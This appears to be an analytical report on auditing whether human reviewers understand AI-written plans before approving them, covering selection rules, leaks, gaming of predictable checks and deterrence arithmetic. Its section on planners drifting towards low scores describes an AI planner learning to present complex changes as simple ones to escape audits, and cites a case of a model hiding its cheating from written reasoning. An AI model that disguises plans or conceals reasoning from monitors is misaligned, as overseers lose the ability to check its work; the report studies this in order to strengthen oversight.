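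In early 2017, Wada passed on a preliminary list and then a final one with 47 names. This time many of the audits were still under way, so KPMG could have improved the files much more. But one partner became suspicious when Sweet warned her about an inspection. Her concerns reached the firm's management, which told the PCAOB before anyone had changed the relevant workpapers. The PCAOB then inspected ten other banks to replace the compromised 2016 inspections and found deficiencies in the loan-loss work at six of them. The ten banks were not a random sample, so nobody can say exactly how much the leak had improved the results.

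When the SEC brought its first charges over the leak of confidential PCAOB data, an enforcement director described the leak as "literally stealing the exam" (*Six Accountants Charged with Using Leaked Confidential PCAOB Data*, 2018). KPMG paid a $50 million penalty that covered both the leak and cheating in internal training exams. Staff had shared answers, and some had edited a web link to lower the pass mark, in certain cases passing with fewer than 25% of answers correct. An organisation that gives its reviewers short quizzes about their plans should expect similar cheating.

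Random selection would not have prevented any of this, since Wada could have read out a random list just as easily. Comprehension auditors therefore have to keep their selections secret whichever method they use. A reviewer who learns of an audit a week early can study the plan, which makes it hard for auditors to find out what the reviewer understood when approving it. Locking the evidence early also helps. KPMG now locks its workpapers within two business days of issuing a report, and an organisation could likewise lock the log of each review, including the reviewer's questions and comments, as soon as the reviewer approves the plan.

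### Schedules that people can learn

People can also predict checks without a leak if the checks follow a pattern. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has many of its air monitors measure particle pollution one day in every six, and it publishes the dates in advance. A random schedule would have cost more to administer. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite data to compare monitored and unmonitored days around 1,193 sites from 2001 to 2013, and found 1.6% less particle pollution on the monitored days.

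Chance or the weather is unlikely to explain the gap in pollution between monitored and unmonitored days. There was no gap around sites with daily measurements. When a monitor closed, the gap disappeared because pollution rose on the formerly monitored days and hardly changed on the others. People had apparently been holding pollution down on days when the monitors were running, so the official readings made the air look cleaner than it usually was.

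The gap averaged only 1.6%, but it exceeded 7% when the county's pollution in the previous month had been above the annual legal limit, which is when a bad reading would have mattered most. It almost vanished when the air had recently been good. Zou also found that local governments were 10% more likely on monitored days to issue public pollution warnings, which ask people to drive less and save energy. Reviewers might similarly take a predictable audit seriously mainly when their team has just failed one.

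Predictability made a bigger difference in a randomised experiment with fish sellers in Chile, which bans the sale of Pacific hake each September to let the species reproduce. Inspectors visited some groups of market vendors on a fixed weekly schedule and others on varying days. Vendors caught selling hake lost the fish and paid a $200 fine, about two weeks' earnings. Researchers sent mystery shoppers to try to buy hake. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2022), in *Slippery Fish*, found that unpredictable visits reduced the share of stalls with hake for sale by 19 percentage points compared with uninspected markets. The reduction with predictable visits was 6 points, which could have been due to chance.

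The vendors moved between markets during the week. Those inspected on a predictable schedule seem to have learned which of their markets the inspectors skipped and kept selling there. This part of the evidence is weaker because the inspectors chose the markets themselves, but reviewers who know that nobody audits routine plans would probably adapt in a similar way.

Vendors also learned from the inspections. They hid hake in coolers, or put it on ice and claimed to have frozen it before the ban, an excuse that inspectors tended to accept. By the end of the month, nearly 70% of the stalls still selling hake in inspected areas used one of these tricks. Weekly visits reduced sales by 16 points, but visits twice a week reduced them by only 7. The difference could be chance, but Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak suggest that vendors learned the loopholes sooner when visits were more frequent. Reviewers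 similarly learn from each comprehension audit what auditors ask. If auditors always begin with "how could this plan fail?", reviewers will soon have an AI prepare an answer for every plan. Auditors should therefore vary their questions as well as their selections.

When people run their own monitoring, they can interrupt it. Mu, Rubin and Zou's *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* tested whether air monitors tended to shut down when local governments had issued pollution alerts, and found suspicious clusters in 14 metropolitan areas. A reviewer could do something similar by taking leave whenever an audit notice arrives. This is less attractive under Bodkin and colleagues' rule that work goes on hold until the audit meeting takes place.

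### Thresholds that people can stay below

A cut-off in the selection rule gives people a reason to stay on the side that gets less scrutiny. In Spain, a special tax unit monitors firms that report more than €6 million in annual revenue. It has more auditors per firm than the rest of the tax authority, and they are more experienced. Firms on both sides of the line face the same tax rates and reporting requirements, so if unusually many firms report revenue just below it, the monitoring is probably the reason.

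*Under the Radar* (Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez, 2015) found such a cluster in every year from 1995 to 2007. It estimated that firms that responded to the line reduced their reported revenue by €276,000 to €520,000, or 4.6% to 8.7%. Their reported costs suggested that at least part of this reduction came from hiding revenue rather than selling less. Spain also gave small firms a corporate tax rate five percentage points lower, but firms did not cluster below the separate revenue limit for that rate. Many apparently cared more about avoiding close monitoring than about qualifying for the lower rate.

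The easiest way to stay below a stakes threshold is to split the plan. Suppose auditors examine every plan with stakes of 50 or more and no others. They will audit a migration with stakes of 100, but if the reviewer asks the planner to divide it into ten plans with stakes of 10 each, they will audit none of it. When audit probabilities are proportional to stakes, splitting achieves much less. If the original plan has a 48.8% chance of being audited, there is a 39% chance that at least one of the ten smaller plans is. The expected number of audits is still 0.488, although each audit now covers only a tenth of the migration.

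Proportional weights work well here because a small change in a plan's risk score changes its audit probability only slightly. Rounding the scores can make that change much larger. If the organisation scores every plan as 1, 10 or 100, a plan just below the top class has a tenth of the audit probability of one just inside it, and a slightly more modest description may be enough to move a plan down. Finer scores are safer, and so is rating related plans as a group.

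### Reviewers who read what gets audited

A reviewer with limited time will tend to read most carefully where an audit is likely, which need not be bad. Suppose the invented organisation publishes its stakes weighting, and its reviewers shift their attention from routine plans to high-stakes ones. This halves the failure rate on high-stakes plans to 10% but triples the rate on routine plans to 15%. The number of comprehension failures rises from 70 to 135, but the total stakes of the affected plans fall from 1,285 to 855. An organisation that cares mainly about exposure would want this response.

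The benefit depends on accurate stakes scores. Reviewers who rely on them will be least attentive to dangerous plans that look routine. Reviewers may also get into the habit of skimming and do it on high-stakes plans. Failures across the organisation would almost double, but the raw audit results would not show this, because auditors would find about 4.2 failures per quarter instead of 6.3.

Adaptation is more harmful when auditors select approvals by how the reviewer behaved. A reviewer can't easily change which database a plan touches, but can easily leave a 3,000-word plan open for 12 minutes while doing something else. They can also open every attachment, ask the planner a stock question, or have an AI write two thoughtful comments. Most of the attention metrics proposed by Bodkin and colleagues have this weakness because they record what reviewers do with a plan, not what they understand.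 Reviewers' behavior becomes less informative once they know it affects selection.

This can happen even when reviewers are honest. A manager might tell the team that approvals without comments are more likely to be audited, and conscientious people will start writing comments because they believe the company wants them. The comments may help a little, since writing one requires some thought. But the auditors can no longer use missing comments to find the reviewers who understood least.

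### Planners that drift towards low scores

The AI system that writes the plans may adapt too, even if it has no information about the selection rule. Its developer might train it on approval outcomes, rewarding plans that go ahead and penalising plans that come back for revision. If auditors hold plans with high risk scores before execution, more of those plans will come back. Training will then favour features common in low-scoring plans, such as shorter text, familiar wording, fewer listed dependencies, or one large change presented as ten small ones. Training strengthens any feature that tends to accompany a reward, so this can happen without the planner intending to avoid audits.

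Some of this drift would be useful, since reviewers understand simple plans more easily. But a complicated plan with a simple description can earn the same reward as a plan that really is simple. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes Google's safety documentation on a related effect in a small training run that put pressure on a model's written reasoning. Terms related to cheating on the task fell by 61%, but the share of cheating that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

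Keeping the rule secret does not prevent this kind of drift, because outcomes cause it whether or not the planner knows the rule. Keeping audit holds and results out of the planner's training data helps, although reviewers' own rejections may still carry some of the same signal. Uniform selection also removes part of the pressure, because a plan with a low score is then as likely to be held as any other. Plans whose reviewers pass the audit would still have an advantage, but rewarding that is much better than rewarding low scores.

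The organisation can use its access logs to look for drift. If plans list fewer dependencies over time but the logs show them touching as many systems as before, only the descriptions have become simpler.

### A falling hit rate without any improvement

When people adapt to a score, the audit results can look like good news. The accurate anomaly score from the earlier example flags 70% of failures, and 35% of the approvals it flags are failures (its hit rate). If the reviewers who skim learned what triggers a flag and avoided it, the score might flag only 20% of failures. It would still flag 93 sound approvals but only 14 failures, so its hit rate would drop to 13%.

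Failures in the quarterly audits fall from about 14 to about five. As the last column shows, the same fall would appear if reviewers had really started to read their plans, so a manager may well conclude that they have.

| | Before | Reviewers learn the score | Reviewers really improve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension failures | 70 | 70 | 21 |
| Failures flagged | 49 | 14 | 15 |
| Sound approvals flagged | 93 | 93 | 98 |
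| Hit rate among flagged approvals | 35% | 13% | 13% |
| Average failures found in 40 audits of flagged approvals | 13.8 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Failures without a flag | 21 | 56 | 6 |
| Failure rate among all approvals | 7% | 7% | 2.1% |

Auditing more flagged approvals would not distinguish the two cases, because the hit rate is the same in both. The number of flags is also nearly the same, 107 in one case and 113 in the other. The cases differ in their unflagged approvals, which contain 56 failures in one case and six in the other. To detect this difference, the auditors need a random sample that includes unflagged approvals.

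A quarter with no more than one audit failure would be encouraging but far from conclusive evidence that reviewers had improved. If the organisation used all 40 of a quarter's audits on a uniform sample, it would see such a result 80% of the time if reviewers had improved and 22% of the time if they had not. Over a year of uniform audits, the expected number of failures is three with the improvement and 11 without it, and the auditors would rarely confuse the two cases.

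The PCAOB was in a similar position in 2016, when it could not tell from KPMG's improved inspection results that the firm had known in advance which audits would be inspected.

### Keeping the rule secret or publishing it

The main argument for secrecy is that people can't adapt to a rule they don't know. An anomaly score that is accurate today may stay accurate for a few quarters if nobody outside the audit team knows what goes into it. That may help a lot if an organisation urgently needs to find failures.

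But reviewers can work out a rule from its results. Suppose auditors examine only flagged approvals, which are long plans approved in under a minute and make up 14% of the total. If five colleagues compare their five audits, they will find that all of them fit this description, which would happen only about once in 17,000 times under uniform selection. Reviewers will also find some false patterns, but with 40 audits a quarter they will soon have enough cases to check their guesses. Secrecy also depends on the audit team, whose members may change jobs, as Sweet did. An organisation should assume that a secret rule will leak and decide in advance how it would detect a leak.

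A secret rule is also hard to challenge. A score based on the time of approval might keep selecting the night shift, and one based on unopened attachments might keep selecting a reviewer who prints them. If the rule is public, these people can object and the organisation can correct the score. Colleagues can also check that the auditors aren't using "risk" as an excuse to pursue someone they dislike, which matters even if the audits don't lead to discipline.

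Publishing the selection rule can even improve behaviour. In *Audit Rule Disclosure and Tax Compliance*, Di Gregorio, Paradisi and Sartori studied an Italian policy that told taxpayers their audit risk would drop if they declared revenues above a threshold based on their predicted revenues. They identified conditions under which disclosing such a rule produces better compliance than a secret rule with equal audit probabilities. A comprehension programme could similarly lower the audit probability of reviewers who explain a plan to a colleague in a short recorded conversation before approving it. But the explanation has to be hard to fake, and the lower probability has to stay well above zero.

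The case for publishing the selection weights is strongest for those based on stakes. Reviewers who know that dangerous plans attract more audits will read those plans more carefully, and they can do little to change a plan's stakes score if it depends on access rights and spending limits. Signs of inattention have the weakest case for publication because they stop being useful once reviewers know what they are. An organisation could publish its stakes weights and the lowest audit probability that any approval can have, and say that it also uses signs of inattention, without listing them. It could change those signs every few quarters and publish the old ones when it retires them. Until then, someone outside the audit team, such as a staff representative, should be able to inspect the full rule. In every case, the organisation needs to keep the result of the draw secret until the auditors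 notify the reviewer.

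## How likely an audit must be to make careless approval a bad bet

Reviewers who cannot predict which approvals will be audited may still decide that an audit is too unlikely to worry about. Whether a small chance of an audit makes them read a plan depends on how much effort they save by skimming and how serious the consequences of failing an audit are.

Game theorists have studied this kind of choice since the 1960s, when they began to analyse arms control inspections. In their models, an inspector with limited resources faces someone who may gain by breaking a rule. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys later applications to auditing, insurance and environmental monitoring. According to *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996), the ideal inspection scheme makes the other side choose to obey.

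### The deterrence condition

Suppose that reading a plan carefully takes a reviewer an effort e more than skimming it. If the reviewer skims, auditors examine the approval with probability p and detect the failure with probability d, and failing costs the reviewer C. Skimming saves e for certain and has an expected cost of p × d × C, so careful reading pays when:

p × d × C ≥ e, or C/e ≥ 1/(p × d)

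If auditors detect 80% of failures, then to deter careless approval under uniform selection, the penalty for a failed audit must be about 31 times the effort saved (1/(0.04 × 0.8)). Under pure stakes weighting, a routine plan has a one in 205 chance of being audited, so the multiple rises to 256. It is 26 for a medium-stakes plan and 2.6 for a high-stakes plan.

These multiples apply to different amounts of effort, because dangerous plans usually take longer to read. The table assumes that skimming saves ten minutes on a routine plan, half an hour on a medium one and two hours on a high-stakes one.

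| Class of plan | Time saved by skimming | Required cost of failing, uniform selection | Required cost of failing, stakes weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes | 2 hours | 62.5 hours | 5.1 hours |
| Medium | 30 minutes | 15.6 hours | 12.8 hours |
| Routine | 10 minutes | 5.2 hours | 42.7 hours |

Uniform selection deters skimming least on the plans that take longest to read, while weighting by stakes deters it least on routine plans. If the penalty for failing an audit is the same for every plan, deterring skimming takes the fewest audits when each plan's audit probability is proportional to the time that skimming it saves. With 40 audits, the probabilities are 23% for high-stakes plans, 5.9% for medium plans and 2% for routine ones. A penalty of 10.7 hours of the reviewer's time is then enough to make careful reading the better choice for every plan.

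The condition assumes that a careful reader always passes. If auditors wrongly fail one careful reader in ten, reading carefully reduces the chance of failing an audit by 70 percentage points instead of 80, and the multiple under uniform selection rises from 31 to 36. Both wrongly failing careful readers and missing people who skimmed therefore weaken deterrence.

The auditors also have to keep auditing when they find nothing. If every reviewer reads carefully, 1,800 hours of auditing a quarter will produce only clean results, and a manager may want to cut the programme. Reviewers who expect the cut have less reason to read carefully. Bernhard von Stengel describes how an inspector can induce legal behaviour by committing to a strategy in advance. For an organisation, this means fixing the audit budget for a year or more and not cutting it after a run of passes.

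### Skimming for a whole quarter

An average reviewer in the invented organisation approves 28 routine plans per quarter. If the reviewer skims all of them, the chance that auditors examine at least one is 68% (1 − 0.96^28) under uniform selection and 13% under stakes weighting. Auditors sometimes miss failures, so the chance of getting caught at least once falls to 60% and 10% respectively.

Over 28 plans, the chance of getting caught rises to 60%, but the time saved also rises to four hours and 40 minutes. If every failed audit carries the same penalty, the calculation gives the same answer for 28 plans as for one. If only the first failure in a quarter has consequences, the penalty needed to deter careless approval under uniform selection rises from 5.2 hours to 7.8.

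Stating the risk per quarter can still change behaviour, because people do not always see how small risks add up. Someone who ignores a 4% chance on each plan may take a 68% chance per quarter seriously. An organisation that wants its reviewers to understand the risk could publish both figures. The quarterly figure is more useful to a reviewer deciding whether to skim plans routinely, and most skimming is probably habitual.

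### What a blameless failure costs

The audits that Bodkin and colleagues propose carry no personal penalties, but failing one takes up the reviewer's time. Suppose a reviewer who fails spends four hours studying the plan again and 90 minutes at a follow-up meeting, or five and a half hours in total. In the table above, that is just enough to deter skimming on routine plans under uniform selection and on high-stakes plans under stakes weighting, but not for any other combination.

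Having to answer for a careless approval adds to this penalty. The audit report goes to the people examined, their managers and the laboratory's leadership. For many professionals, having a director read that they could not explain their own decision would be worse than five hours of extra work. How much this matters varies from person to person, and nobody has measured it.

Pausing work can be far more disruptive than the remedial hours, but mostly for other people. Bodkin and colleagues make an executive responsible for the remedy after a failed audit, which gives the people who set reviewers' workloads a reason to leave enough time for reading. But pausing works poorly for routine plans. It may hold up three teams if the plan is a database migration, but if the plan was a change to a log file that was finished days ago, there is nothing to pause. Under stakes weighting, routine plans therefore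 have both the lowest chance of being audited and the mildest consequences for failing.

An organisation could add personal penalties, such as a lower bonus. These would raise C, but they would also give reviewers more reason to hide confusion, dispute every verdict or refuse any plan they might have to explain later. The penalties could also be unfair. Bodkin and colleagues discuss the "moral crumple zone", in which a person takes the blame for a system they could neither understand nor control. Part of their answer is that responsibility lies with the whole team, which does not help a reviewer who approved a plan alone.

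Some remedies take up a reviewer's time without punishing them. After failing an audit, a reviewer might have to explain each of the next 20 plans to a colleague before approving it. At 15 minutes each, that adds five hours and roughly doubles the time lost by failing. The explanations also give the reviewer practice, and the organisation can defend them as training. But if their real purpose is to make failing unpleasant, reviewers will notice, and the programme will no longer seem blameless.

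### Accountability in simulated cockpits

Bodkin and colleagues expect greater care because of research by Kathleen Mosier's group, but that research supports the expectation less firmly than their summary suggests. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) describes experiments in which students and commercial pilots performed simulated flight tasks with automated aids. In both groups, participants who felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors. But conscientious people may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check their instruments, so the comparison does not show that accountability caused the checking.

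The pilots' results raise further doubt. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found in *Automation Bias* that imposing accountability on some pilots had no significant effect on their performance. A difference in performance appeared only in a later analysis, which grouped pilots by how accountable they said they felt.

A smaller experiment had a more encouraging result. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students performed a simulated combat task with a decision aid that was 60% or 80% reliable. Students with the less reliable aid misidentified more targets, but this difference disappeared among those the experimenters had made accountable.

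These results suggest that telling reviewers they are accountable may not be enough to make them feel accountable. Seeing auditors examine a colleague might do more. The pilots also tended to "remember" cues they had expected but never saw. Reviewers may also sincerely describe checks they never made, so auditors should compare their accounts with the log of the review.

### Village roads, mayors and taxpayers

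Field studies of audits involve larger stakes and real penalties. *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) describes an experiment in 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with government money. Each project normally had about a 4% chance of a government audit, the same as an approval in the invented organisation under uniform selection. Before construction began, Olken told randomly selected villages that they would certainly be audited. Engineers later dug samples from the finished roads to estimate what each had actually cost.

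In villages with the usual 4% chance of an audit, the engineers could not account for 27.7% of the reported spending on roads. Making an audit certain reduced this share by about eight percentage points. Estimates range from under five points to about nine, depending on the statistical method, and the lowest could be due to chance. The reduction was no larger in villages that auditors also visited during construction than in those they visited only afterwards, so it seems to have come from the threat of an audit and not from corrections.

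Almost 20% of spending was still missing when an audit was certain. In the deterrence condition, p was 1, but d × C must often have been small. Auditors reported problems in 90% of villages, but most were procedural, such as missing receipts, and did not prove theft. Prosecutions were rare, and the main sanction was that auditors read their findings aloud at an open village meeting. Olken's estimates suggest that missing spending fell to about 6% where the village head faced re-election within two years. To deter reviewers from skimming plans, it may therefore help more to detect skimming reliably and make failure matter to the reviewer than to audit more plans.

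The audits also shifted some of the misconduct. Project officials who knew they would be audited gave more jobs to their relatives, which the auditors did not check. A reviewer who expects questions about how a plan works might neglect what auditors never ask about, such as whether the organisation needs the plan at all.

Brazil began choosing municipalities for audit by public lottery in 2003 and had audited 1,949 of them by early 2015. Auditors spend one or two weeks examining how a municipality has spent federal money. In *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption*, Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2017) compared previously audited municipalities with others having their first audit. The previously audited municipalities had about 8% fewer acts of corruption and were about 20% more likely to face legal action later. In their model, fitted to the data, legal costs account for 72% of the reduction in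 corruption.

The average chance of selection was 1.3% in any one lottery, but over a mayor's term it ranged from 8.6% to 26.4%, depending on the state. Mayors did not know how many lotteries there would be, so they had to guess their risk, and news of nearby audits seems to have influenced their guesses. Each additional audit of a neighbouring municipality reduced corruption by 7.5% in municipalities with a local AM radio station, but had no detectable effect in those without local media. An organisation could get a similar effect by circulating short accounts of its audits without naming the reviewers.

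In another Brazilian experiment, which Avis and colleagues summarise, the government told 120 municipalities that it would audit 30 of them, chosen at random, in a year's time. The announcement raised their audit risk by about 20 percentage points and cut the share of purchases involving waste or corruption by about 20%. A moderate increase in audit probability can therefore change behaviour when the penalties include prosecution, but it may achieve less in a blameless programme.

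In *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat*, Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011) tested audits on a representative sample of more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half and did not audit the rest. The following year, it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups. The audits and the letters both increased the income that people reported themselves, but had no effect on income reported by employers, banks and other third parties, where there was hardly any evasion to begin with.

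Understanding resembles self-reported income in that only the reviewer knows whether they understood the plan until an auditor asks. This is a reason to expect the threat of an audit to have some effect on reviewers. The Danish result also supports relying on records that the reviewer does not write, such as a log of opened attachments, although a reviewer can open a file without understanding it.

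### Failures that no threat prevents

All three studies concern people who could have obeyed the rules and had something to gain by breaking them. A reviewer, however, may misunderstand a plan even after reading it carefully. This difference matters in the Brazilian data, where auditors recorded mismanagement, such as badly completed documents or poorly stored food, separately from corruption. Avis and colleagues found no detectable effect of past audits on mismanagement. They estimated a reduction of about 2%, but the margin of error was wide enough to include a moderate effect in either direction.

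People can also miss things without noticing that their attention has dropped. In Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA, 80 students monitored gauges and a map in a flight simulation, some with a computer aid that announced events. The aid failed to announce six events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these, against 0.18 for those without it, yet both groups said they had tried equally hard. A penalty probably wouldn't help someone who already believes they are paying full attention.

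A reviewer may also be too overloaded to read every plan. With the reading times assumed above, an average reviewer in the invented organisation needs 13.7 more hours per quarter to read every plan than to skim them all. If the reviewer can spare only ten hours, about 3.7 hours of reading will not happen, however severe the penalty. The audit probabilities can then influence only which plans the reviewer skims.

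A serious disadvantage of uniform selection is that reviewers who want to save time run less risk of an audit by skimming high-stakes plans than routine ones. Skimming both high-stakes plans saves 3.7 hours, and the two together average 0.08 audits. Saving the same time on routine plans means skimming 22 of them, which average 0.88 audits in total. Stakes weighting reverses the order, with 0.98 audits for the two high-stakes plans and 0.11 for the 22 routine ones. Uniform selection gives reviewers no extra reason to read the high-stakes plans first, though many would do so out of good sense.

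An organisation can also deter careless approval by making careful reading easier. Halving the effort of careful reading deters as much as doubling the number of audits, and it also helps honest reviewers who are overloaded, which the threat of an audit does not. Planners that write shorter plans or mark what differs from the last similar one might reduce the effort, as might a lower quota of approvals per reviewer. In the example, careful reading by all 25 reviewers takes about 340 extra hours per quarter, compared with 1,800 hours for the audits. An organisation whose reviewers lack time should fund careful reading before it funds more audits.

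### Concentrating audits where they can deter

Audits that are spread too thinly may deter nobody. The economist Edward Lazear, and separately Jan Eeckhout, Nicola Persico and Petra Todd, have shown that concentrated enforcement can deter some people when the same amount spread evenly would deter none. This is a serious objection to uniform selection and to any other rule that gives most approvals a small chance of an audit.

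Suppose that any reviewer who fails an audit loses two hours and that skimming saves ten minutes per plan. Under uniform selection, the expected loss from skimming a plan is 0.04 × 0.8 × 120 minutes, or just under four minutes. The 40 audits therefore deter no one, because every reviewer saves time overall by skimming every plan.

Careful reading becomes a reviewer's better choice when the audit probability reaches 10.4%. The organisation could therefore pick nine of its 25 reviewers at random and tell them that all of the quarter's audits will come from their 360 approvals. Each of those approvals would have an 11.1% chance of being audited, so the nine would read their plans carefully. The organisation would get 360 careful readings instead of none, with no extra auditing. Repeating the random draw each quarter would share the burden fairly.

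The argument assumes that reviewers all respond alike. If 15 of the 25 were embarrassed enough by a failed audit to count it as six hours of lost time, while the other ten still counted it as two, uniform selection would give those 15 an expected loss of 11.5 minutes per skimmed plan. That would be enough to make them read all 600 of their plans carefully, whereas concentrating the audits on nine people would reduce careful readings to 360. Spreading audits is therefore better when many reviewers respond to a small risk, and concentrating them is better when almost none do. None of the three field studies compared audit probabilities as low as 0.5% and 4%, so an organisation would have to find out how its own reviewers respond.

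Concentrating the audits on nine reviewers would also make the estimated failure rate too low. The sample looks representative because the lottery chooses the nine at random and, before the quarter begins, each approval still has a 4% chance of being audited. But the auditors examine only people who know they are being checked, much as Zou's air monitors recorded pollution only on days when local people expected monitoring. The organisation would learn nothing about the other 16 reviewers, who have just been told that nobody will check their work.

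Stakes weighting also concentrates audits, but less sharply, and on plans instead of people. It makes sense for the same reason, and it puts the extra pressure where a misunderstanding could do the most damage. If an organisation uses it for deterrence, a one in 205 chance of an audit will not make reviewers read routine plans unless they care a great deal about failing. Reserving some audits for a uniform draw raises that chance but reduces the pressure on dangerous plans.

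### Behaviour just after an audit

A reviewer who has just been audited may feel safe for a while. In laboratory experiments on tax evasion, people often cheat more immediately after an audit. Researchers call this the bomb crater effect, after soldiers who supposedly sheltered in fresh craters because they believed no two shells would land in the same place. If auditors draw independently for each approval, a recent audit does not make another less likely, and under uniform selection about one audited reviewer in three will face another audit within ten approvals.

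Under fixed rotation, or once a reviewer reaches a cap on audits, a reviewer who has just been audited is right to think another audit won't come soon. A fixed total eventually makes this true for every reviewer. Von Stengel's result about inducing legal behaviour holds only while inspections remain. If reviewers know that the quota is 40 and can count the audits, they know after the fortieth that no more are coming.

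Field studies provide evidence against the bomb crater effect, at least over longer periods. Danish taxpayers reported more income in the year after an audit. In Brazil, a municipality that had just been audited was exempt from the next three to twelve audit lotteries, depending on the rules at the time. Even so, where a second audit fell within the same mayor's term, Avis and colleagues found 12.7% less corruption than in municipalities without an earlier audit. Being audited apparently raised mayors' estimates of the risk or consequences of being caught by more than the exemption lowered them. Neither study can rule out a relapse of a few weeks, which could cover dozens of plan approvals.

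Felipe Varas, Iván Marinovic and Andrzej Skrzypacz modelled when an inspector should visit at random and when on a schedule. In their model, random inspections at a constant rate are best if the main purpose is to keep people working hard, because the incentive never lapses. Periodic reviews can be better if the inspector mainly wants up-to-date information, since a second visit soon after the first is unlikely to reveal much. In intermediate cases, the best policy can be to wait for a fixed period after each inspection and then inspect at random.

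Their model concerns quality that builds up or decays gradually, such as the condition of a factory. A reviewer's general knowledge of a system also changes gradually, so an organisation could reasonably test it on a fixed date each year. But attention can vary from plan to plan. A reviewer can read one plan thoroughly and skim the next an hour later, and preparing for a scheduled audit in March does not improve the review of a plan skimmed in January.

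## Combining a uniform share with risk weights

A mixed design selects some audits uniformly at random and the rest by risk weight. If an organisation moves a modest share of its audits from stakes weighting to uniform selection, it gets a much steadier estimate of its failure rate and reviewers have more reason to read routine plans, while auditors still find most of the exposure.

### Four kinds of mixed design

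The simplest mixed design uses two separate samples. The invented organisation could draw ten of its 40 audits uniformly from the full list of approvals and the other 30 by stakes. This design is easy to explain, and auditors can report the uniform results on their own without weights, as Bodkin and colleagues recommend. But ten audits give only a rough estimate of the failure rate. If one ends in failure, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 2% to 40%. An organisation that looks only at this sample also ignores the evidence from the other 30 audits.

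Auditors can instead make one draw in which each approval's audit probability p is a weighted sum of the two rules:

p = u × 0.04 + (1 − u) × s/205

In this formula, u is the uniform share of the budget and s is the plan's stakes. The selection probability is 0.04 under pure uniform selection and s/205 under pure stakes weighting. The results are almost the same as with two samples, but all 40 audits enter a single inverse-probability estimate. An approval drawn this way also belongs to neither a uniform nor a stakes-weighted part, so a reviewer can't conclude from the audit notice that the auditors found the plan suspicious.

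A third design divides approvals into risk strata and sets a minimum audit rate for each. The auditors might examine exactly 19 of the 50 high-stakes approvals, 12 of the 250 medium ones and 9 of the 700 routine ones, so the workload is fixed in advance. The weakness of this design is that people can keep approvals just below the boundary of a higher stratum, as Spanish firms did with the revenue threshold.

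Game theorists derive audit probabilities from how people will respond to them. "Audit Games", by Jeremiah Blocki and colleagues, does this for organisations such as hospitals, where staff may look at records they have no reason to see. In the model, the auditor commits in advance to an audit probability for each possible target and to a level of punishment, which also harms the organisation. The employee then chooses the violation with the best expected payoff. The auditor looks for the probabilities and punishment level that leave the organisation best off given the employee's choice.

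For plan approvals, the temptation is to save time by skimming. The audit probabilities of 23%, 5.9% and 2%, which made skimming equally unattractive for high-stakes, medium and routine plans, are a simple case of this approach. The approach requires the organisation to know what tempts its reviewers, which nobody has measured. It could also give a plan that no one gains by skimming an audit probability of zero, although a careful reviewer may still misunderstand that plan. An organisation that sets probabilities this way therefore also needs a minimum audit probability.

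### A quarter of the budget

Suppose the invented organisation makes one draw with a quarter of its budget uniform.

| Class of plan | Audit probability | Average audits | Average failures found | Stakes resting on failures found | Correction weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes | 37.6% | 18.8 | 3.76 | 376 | 2.7 |
| Medium | 4.7% | 11.6 | 1.16 | 12 | 21 |
| Routine | 1.4% | 9.6 | 0.48 | 0.5 | 73 |
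| All | | 40 | 5.40 | 388 | |

The auditors find 78% of the exposure they would find with pure stakes weighting, and more than seven times as much as they would with uniform selection. They miss all ten high-stakes failures in about one of every 110 quarters.

In return, the number of routine audits almost triples, from 3.4 to 9.6. The largest correction weight, which is one divided by the lowest audit probability, falls from 205 to 73, so a single routine failure adds 7.3 percentage points to the estimated failure rate instead of 20.5. The standard deviation of that estimate falls from 8.7 points to 5.5. It would be about 8 points if the auditors used only the ten uniform audits, so using every result makes the estimate more precise.

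Skimming routine plans also becomes riskier. A reviewer who skims all 28 routine plans in a quarter has a 32% chance of having to explain at least one, up from 13%. To deter skimming on a single routine plan, the penalty for failing an audit has to be 92 times the effort saved, down from 256.

When failure rates are lowest for high-stakes plans and highest for routine ones, as in the earlier reversed case, the mix still finds 80% of the exposure that pure stakes weighting finds. It also reduces the standard deviation of the estimated failure rate from 17 percentage points to 10.

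A minimum audit probability can do slightly better than a uniform share. The uniform share adds one percentage point to every approval's probability, including high-stakes plans that don't need it. The organisation could instead guarantee routine plans the same 1.37% and allocate the remaining audits according to stakes. It would then find 416 units of exposure instead of 388, mostly by auditing medium plans less often. But the weighted sum is easier to explain, and it gives a plan with stakes of 3 a higher audit probability than one with stakes of 1, whereas a minimum may give both the same probability.

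### How large the uniform share should be

The first table gives the effect of the uniform share on finding and measuring failures.

| Uniform share | Failures found | Stakes resting on them | Largest correction weight | Standard deviation, failure rate | Standard deviation, exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.3 | 500 | 205 | 8.7 points | 400 |
| 10% | 5.9 | 455 | 119 | 6.8 points | 420 |
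| 25% | 5.4 | 388 | 73 | 5.5 points | 470 |
| 50% | 4.5 | 276 | 45 | 4.6 points | 580 |
| 75% | 3.7 | 164 | 32 | 4.1 points | 780 |
| 100% | 2.8 | 51 | 25 | 4.1 points | 1,570 |

Each ten-percentage-point increase in the uniform share reduces the exposure found by 45 units. Almost all of the gain in precision comes by the time the share reaches 50%, and going from 75% to 100% makes practically no difference to the estimated failure rate. An organisation that wants both to find exposure and to estimate the failure rate therefore has little reason to go above 50%.

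The second table covers deterrence. Its last column uses the reading times assumed earlier.

| Uniform share | Chance of an audit for a reviewer who skims 28 routine plans | Required cost of failing on a routine plan, as a multiple of effort saved | Cost of failing that deters skimming in every class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 13% | 256 | 42.7 hours |
| 10% | 21% | 149 | 24.8 hours |
| 25% | 32% | 92 | 15.3 hours |
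| 50% | 47% | 56 | 14.1 hours |
| 75% | 59% | 40 | 16.5 hours |
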